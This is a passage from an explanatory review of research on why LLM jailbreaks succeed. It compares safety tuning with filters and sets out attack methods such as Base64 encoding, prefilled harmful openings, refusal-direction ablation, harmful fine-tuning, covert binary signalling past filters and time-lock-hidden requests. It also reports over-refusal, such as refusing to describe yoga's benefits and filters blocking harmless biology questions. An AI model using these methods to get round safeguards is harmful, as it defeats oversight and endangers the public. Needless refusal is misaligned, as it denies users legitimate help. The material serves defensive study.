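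The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are the best sign that a safeguard other than a request filter can work. Its service blocked hardly any plain requests about chemistry or explosives, yet the study found no universal jailbreak in either domain. This may be due to safety tuning or to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning or answer. Fable 5's figures are all 100%, but they can't be used to judge its tuning because the model itself never had to refuse.

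In the study of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the prompts from the adaptive search, and Fable 5 replied to 56.1%. Among the prompts they answered, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. So most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to reply. Persuasive rewording succeeded on 3.1% of the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.7% of those that Fable 5 answered, and this difference may well come from tuning. Both comparisons are imperfect because the prompts that Fable 5 answered were probably the less suspicious ones.

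A proper test would attack one model in four forms: untuned and tuned, each with and without filters. The 2025 replay of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers came close, but its reported results don't include an untuned model behind the filters, so we can't tell how many attacks the filters would have stopped if Anthropic had never trained Claude to refuse. The replay also used the same prompts throughout. Attackers should adapt to each form separately, since the best attack on a filtered model may be needlessly elaborate for an unfiltered one. Testers could also compare developers' tuning by putting the same filter in front of every company's model.

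Each form should also be tested on harmless requests. FAR.AI scored only resistance to harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. When Fable 5 launched in June, its filter blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also rewards models for answering harmless requests. But it tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any safety classifiers, so a difference in scores between the two groups could come from either tuning or filters.

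Only the developer can run the full test on a closed commercial model, because outsiders can't switch off its filters or get an untuned copy. If a model's weights are public, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's are, anyone with enough computing power could attack the tuned model alone, then attack it again with their own filter added.

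## Why safety tuning leaves gaps: explanations and impossibility proofs

Comparing companies' models shows how well each withstands attack, but not why attacks on tuned models keep succeeding. Researchers have looked for the cause in what developers train a model to do, in the wording of its answers, and in its internal signals. Others have tried to prove that no tuning or filter could stop every attack.

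### Conflicting aims and uneven training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons jailbreaks work, which later papers still cite. They called one competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless in itself, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening.

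Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and other models from early 2023, all now obsolete, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt told it to open with an agreeable phrase, and with 6% when the prompt told it to open with a plain greeting. It complied with 25% when the prompt set rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the extra text.

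The other proposed cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety tuning does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it has never learned to refuse. The clearest example used Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the code in pretraining, but its safety tuning probably included few or no requests written in it. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests when both request and answer were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the code. GPT-4's weakness came from something it had learned correctly, as with the fragile features of image classifiers.

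The most effective attack combined several of these tricks and worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude thus resisted a whole class of attack, at least in static tests, although it also refused a harmless request put in the same form. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude.

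Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't resolve the conflict between aims, because it is part of the training objective. They point to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its training rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. Leaving out a further term for ordinary text, this kind of training solves

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀).

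Here r is the reward for answering prompt x with y, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the price of moving. Mathematicians know the exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a harmful answer scores 5 points less than a refusal and λ is 0.5, training divides the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is a large reduction, but it doesn't reach zero. An attacker can cancel it with a prompt that multiplies the same odds by 22,000 in the original model, provided the reward model goes on scoring the two answers as before.

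Both causes are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the reasons for these failures are not understood well enough. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their main evidence is that attacks designed around the two hypotheses worked. The hypotheses are also so broad that nearly any successful jailbreak fits one or the other.

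Google's later work on Gemini is a better test of mismatched generalization, because Google knew what its training had covered. The most effective search method for prompt injections succeeded much more often through the calendar tool, which the training left out, than through the email tool, which it included. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by proposing that attacks a model can resist one at a time may succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

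### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer the effect of tuning reaches. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer y, and compared a tuned model with its own base model at every position k:

KL( π_tuned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

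Safety tuning changes how a model predicts the next token, given a harmful request and the answer so far. For versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the change was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that. A tuned model that has begun a harmful answer will therefore continue it much as an untuned model would.

The researchers also tried the reverse, giving untuned base models the first words of a refusal. The Llama 2 base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The figure for the Gemma base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma scored 0% and 2.1% without that opening, so on plain requests it reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety tuning did.

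A chatbot like this can pass ordinary tests. Suppose the publisher's chatbot never begins a sentence with "The murderer is" but always gives the right name once someone else has written those words. The probability that it writes the whole sentence unaided is 0 × 1 = 0, so a tester who only asks questions will find nothing wrong.

Qi and colleagues think safety training changes only the opening of an answer because training rarely covers answers that start harmfully. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers the model wrote itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the developer to penalise.

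This explains several attacks. The suffix search of 2023 only has to make a compliant opening likely. Someone who samples many answers to one request will eventually get one that doesn't open with a refusal. Fine-tuning can also undo a refusal quickly, because only a few words have to change. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 87.9% of requests harmfully, up from 1.5%, and its predictions changed most at the start of the answer.

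To extend the tuning's effect further into the response, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples that begin as a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The refusal came immediately in half of the training and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the other half. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often each attack worked on the 330 requests.

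| Attack | Original tuning | Deeper tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for choosing words at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a standard test of usefulness, the model's score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The deeper tuning nearly stopped the attack that most resembles its training examples but only halved the success of the suffix search. Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may defeat the deeper tuning. Such attacks later defeated Circuit Breakers, another method that teaches a model to abandon a harmful answer partway through.

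A separate experiment limited how far fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. After training on harmful examples with that limit, Llama 2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% without the limit. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose such a limit, but it can't impose one on people who have downloaded the model.

More recent work suggests that shallow tuning results from current methods and is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

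*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's internal signals when the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn is inserted into the middle of an answer. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly the signals at the marker distinguished it from a harmless one. The signals were much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. So a tuned model can contain information that its answer is harmful long after the opening, without that information affecting what it writes next.

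### The refusal direction

At each token, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chatbots with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in this space controlled refusal in each. Removing activity along that direction made the chatbots stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one chatbot declined to list the health benefits of yoga because they might be dangerous.

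Removing the direction left most other abilities almost unchanged, although scores dropped on a test that includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Tuning therefore seems to have added something close to a switch on top of these models' abilities. This agrees with the fine-tuning finding that memorised books resurfaced after a little extra training.

The discovery matters for jailbreaks only if prompts can have the same effect, and Arditi and colleagues found one that did. In a small Qwen model, an adversarial suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The parts of the model that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The result comes from one suffix on one model, and the researchers do not present it as a full explanation. They add that larger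 commercial models may work differently and that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Later researchers have corrected the claim that there is only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with the same effects and found several that work independently of one another. They also found whole cones of them, meaning sets

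r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero,

in which b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another and every mixture r controls refusal. This does not necessarily make refusal more secure. Wollschläger and colleagues were looking for directions whose removal makes a model answer requests it had refused, so each one they found is another place where refusal can fail.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests. Each category had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper suggests that this is because the categories share a core, with additions specific to each. Removing one direction also left other components of refusal in place, so describing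 refusal as a "switch" is too simple.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which some jailbreaks suppressed a model's signal to refuse but left intact its separate signal that the request was harmful. If this holds widely, it helps explain why a probe of the model's internal signals can catch attacks that the model fails to refuse, unless the attacker has disguised those signals as well.

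Even an ordinary instruction about format can interfere with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that two open 8-billion-parameter models refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test. Wei and colleagues would probably class this as competing objectives, since a model can't both refuse in words and follow the format.

### A proof from mixtures

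All these findings concern the training developers have used so far. A developer might cover more kinds of input, train deeper into the answer and make refusal depend on more of the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that gaps would remain even then.

They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

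P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P is the probability of a whole passage, and α is the bad component's weight before the model receives any text. For example, the publisher's chatbot may have learned about detective novels from reviewers, who never give away endings, and from fan forums, where people give them away freely. Tuning makes the forum's weight, α, very small.

A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is now continuing text from the bad component, given a prompt s, are

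α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A prompt that reads like a fan forum makes the second fraction large, because forum members are much likelier than reviewers to write that way. If every sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor m, then after n sentences they are

α/(1 − α) × mⁿ.

Let m be e, or about 2.72. To bring the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the bad component, the attacker needs mⁿ to equal 99 × (1 − α)/α. Taking logarithms gives

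n = ln 99 + ln((1 − α)/α),

rounded up to a whole sentence.

| Starting weight α | ln 99 | ln((1 − α)/α) | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 | 13.8 | 19 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 | 20.7 | 26 |

Each time the developer makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only about seven more sentences. As long as α isn't zero, some finite prompt will bring out the bad component.

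The theorem requires only that sentences from the bad component raise the logarithm of the odds by more than some minimum on average, which is a weaker condition than a fixed factor. Wolf and colleagues also apply it to common precautions. A fixed opening prompt that tells the model to behave well makes the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Generating N answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds a term in ln N to the amount the attacker must write. With m equal to e, the attacker would need another seven sentences if the answer were chosen from 1,000.

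### Do chatbots behave like the mixture?

The proof is sound, so its relevance depends on its assumptions. The first is that α never reaches zero. In one sense this is nearly always true, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, and reward training with a penalty for drifting from the original model lowers an answer's probability without eliminating it. But the theorem also requires the bad component to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, which a tiny chance of a bad sentence doesn't guarantee. For some kinds of harm, a model may contain no such component. For instance, no prompt can make a chatbot recite a novel published after its training, because the model doesn't contain the text.

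The theorem also assumes that the attacker can write a prompt of any length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail, but current limits are generous, and nineteen sentences fit easily into a prompt of a million tokens. If each sentence multiplied the odds by only 1.001, an attacker facing an α of one in a million would need about 18,400 sentences, or about 370,000 tokens at 20 tokens a sentence, which would still fit. If the factor were 1.0001, the attack would need about 3.7 million tokens and would not fit.

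Weakening the effect of each sentence therefore helps the developer much more than reducing α. Early many-shot experiments had also suggested this, because the slope was hard to change. Tuning may even strengthen each sentence's effect. In rough estimates by Wolf and colleagues, the logarithm of the factor was about five times as large for a tuned Llama 2 model as for its untuned base. They conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to elicit. They leave the conjecture for others to test.

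The most doubtful assumption is that a chatbot behaves like such a mixture. Any model's probabilities can be divided into a better and a worse part, but the theorem also requires that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the model treats the user's text as evidence about how it should write. A base model does treat it that way, because it continues whatever passage it is given. A chatbot reads the user's words in a separate, marked turn, and training can teach it that a rude user is no reason to be rude. If that training succeeded completely, rude sentences would no longer change the odds and m would be 1. The theorem would then set no limit on how safe the model could be, though no one has shown that training can achieve this for every kind of prompt.

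Wolf and colleagues checked their assumptions on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. From the resulting curve, they calculated that about three sentences should be enough to make the original disagreeable, and it took roughly that many. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists. But the model dates from 2023, and getting a chatbot to sound disagreeable is much easier than getting it to explain how to make a weapon, which developers try much harder to prevent.

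### Proofs about filters

The mixture theorem applies only to the model, so a developer could respond by adding a filter. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters judging text by its meaning have their own limits.

Their first argument is that no filter can recognise all malicious computer programs and pass all harmless ones. This follows from Rice's theorem, from 1953, which says that no procedure can always decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem covers idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real ones. They point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

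Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. A user asks the model to encode its answer y with a reversible code g, so that the filter receives only g(y). Any innocent text could be a forbidden text encoded this way, using some choice of g. To guarantee that no forbidden text gets through, the filter would therefore have to block every answer.

The publisher can use a filter that allows the chatbot to say only "Good morning" or "Good evening". A reader can still number the novel's 32 suspects from 0 to 31 and ask for the murderer's number in binary, one digit per conversation, with "morning" for 1 and "evening" for 0. After five conversations, the reader knows who the murderer is.

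The argument assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the filter has no information about which code is in use. But a filter that also reads the prompt may find the code there. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that evaluate the prompt and answer together, and they did not study filters that read a model's internal signals. Anthropic's current classifiers do both. The 2023 proof is therefore a good argument against relying on a filter that reads only answers, a design Anthropic found inadequate for the same reason. It doesn't establish how well the newer designs can work.

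Their third argument is less formal but harder to rebut. An attacker can divide a forbidden task into harmless parts and request each in a separate conversation. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can detect this, because each part is harmless. But the attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the results, so the method helps experts more than beginners.

Wei and colleagues warned that a filter that can't read Base64 won't catch a request written in it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea for prompt filters using a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow for anyone else to solve.

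One such puzzle is to square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Starting from 2, with n = 33, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's setter knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and for this n only the remainder of 1,024 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors, and everyone except the setter has to do all the squarings one after another.

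In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution as the key and hides the result in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Innocent prompts must vary enough to hide a message in. The filter must have much less computing power than the model, which is realistic for filters like Anthropic's. The hardest assumption to accept is that the model is built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and follow what it finds. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but they argue that security flaws that once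 looked artificial have later caused real losses, as when an attacker took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network in 2016.

They also prove that, for any model, they can construct another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes that an imaginary judge decides what is harmful, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult that judge. A similar situation could arise if an AI system one day proposed a business plan whose harm nobody could foresee. But the result has little bearing on filters for weapons recipes, which an expert can recognise.

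Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", but this is stronger than what they proved. They showed that models exist that no external filter can make safe, but not that any company's chatbot is one of them. The conclusion is reasonable for someone who has to filter a model they neither built nor trust. A developer that trained its own model has less reason to fear a hidden puzzle-solver, and can also use a probe to read the model's internal signals, which the filters covered by the theorem cannot read. Those signals might contain traces of a hidden request, because the model would have to decode the request before obeying it.

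### Why imperfect can still be good enough

As before, p(x) is the chance that input x makes a system fail. A perfect defence needs p(x) to be zero for every x an attacker could send, and all these proofs describe conditions under which some x must break it. They don't measure how long an attacker would need to find that x, how much it would cost, or whether the company would close the attacker's account first.

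An attacker who tried all 2¹²⁸ possible keys to a typical message protected by modern encryption would be certain to find the right one. This weakness has no practical importance, because the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Ball and colleagues' proof relies on the same gap between possible and practical, since a filter with enough time could solve the puzzle and catch the attack.

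A defense can also be good enough by making attacks unprofitable. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average for one success. At $1 an attempt and a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a success costs $100,000 on average, which will deter anyone who expects to gain less than that. The acceptable success rate depends on what the attacker gains and on the damage to everyone else. One success in 100,000 might be acceptable if it produces an embarrassing answer, but far too many if it produces working instructions for a biological weapon.

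Based on their proofs, Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling who has access to chatbots and watching what users do. Computer security often faces unsolvable problems, they write, and manages them in this way.

Encryption relies on problems that have resisted decades of public effort to find a shortcut, and cryptographers can estimate how long a search would take. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that finding a jailbreak must be slow. A developer can only measure how long today's attackers need, and a single new technique can cut that time from hours to minutes.
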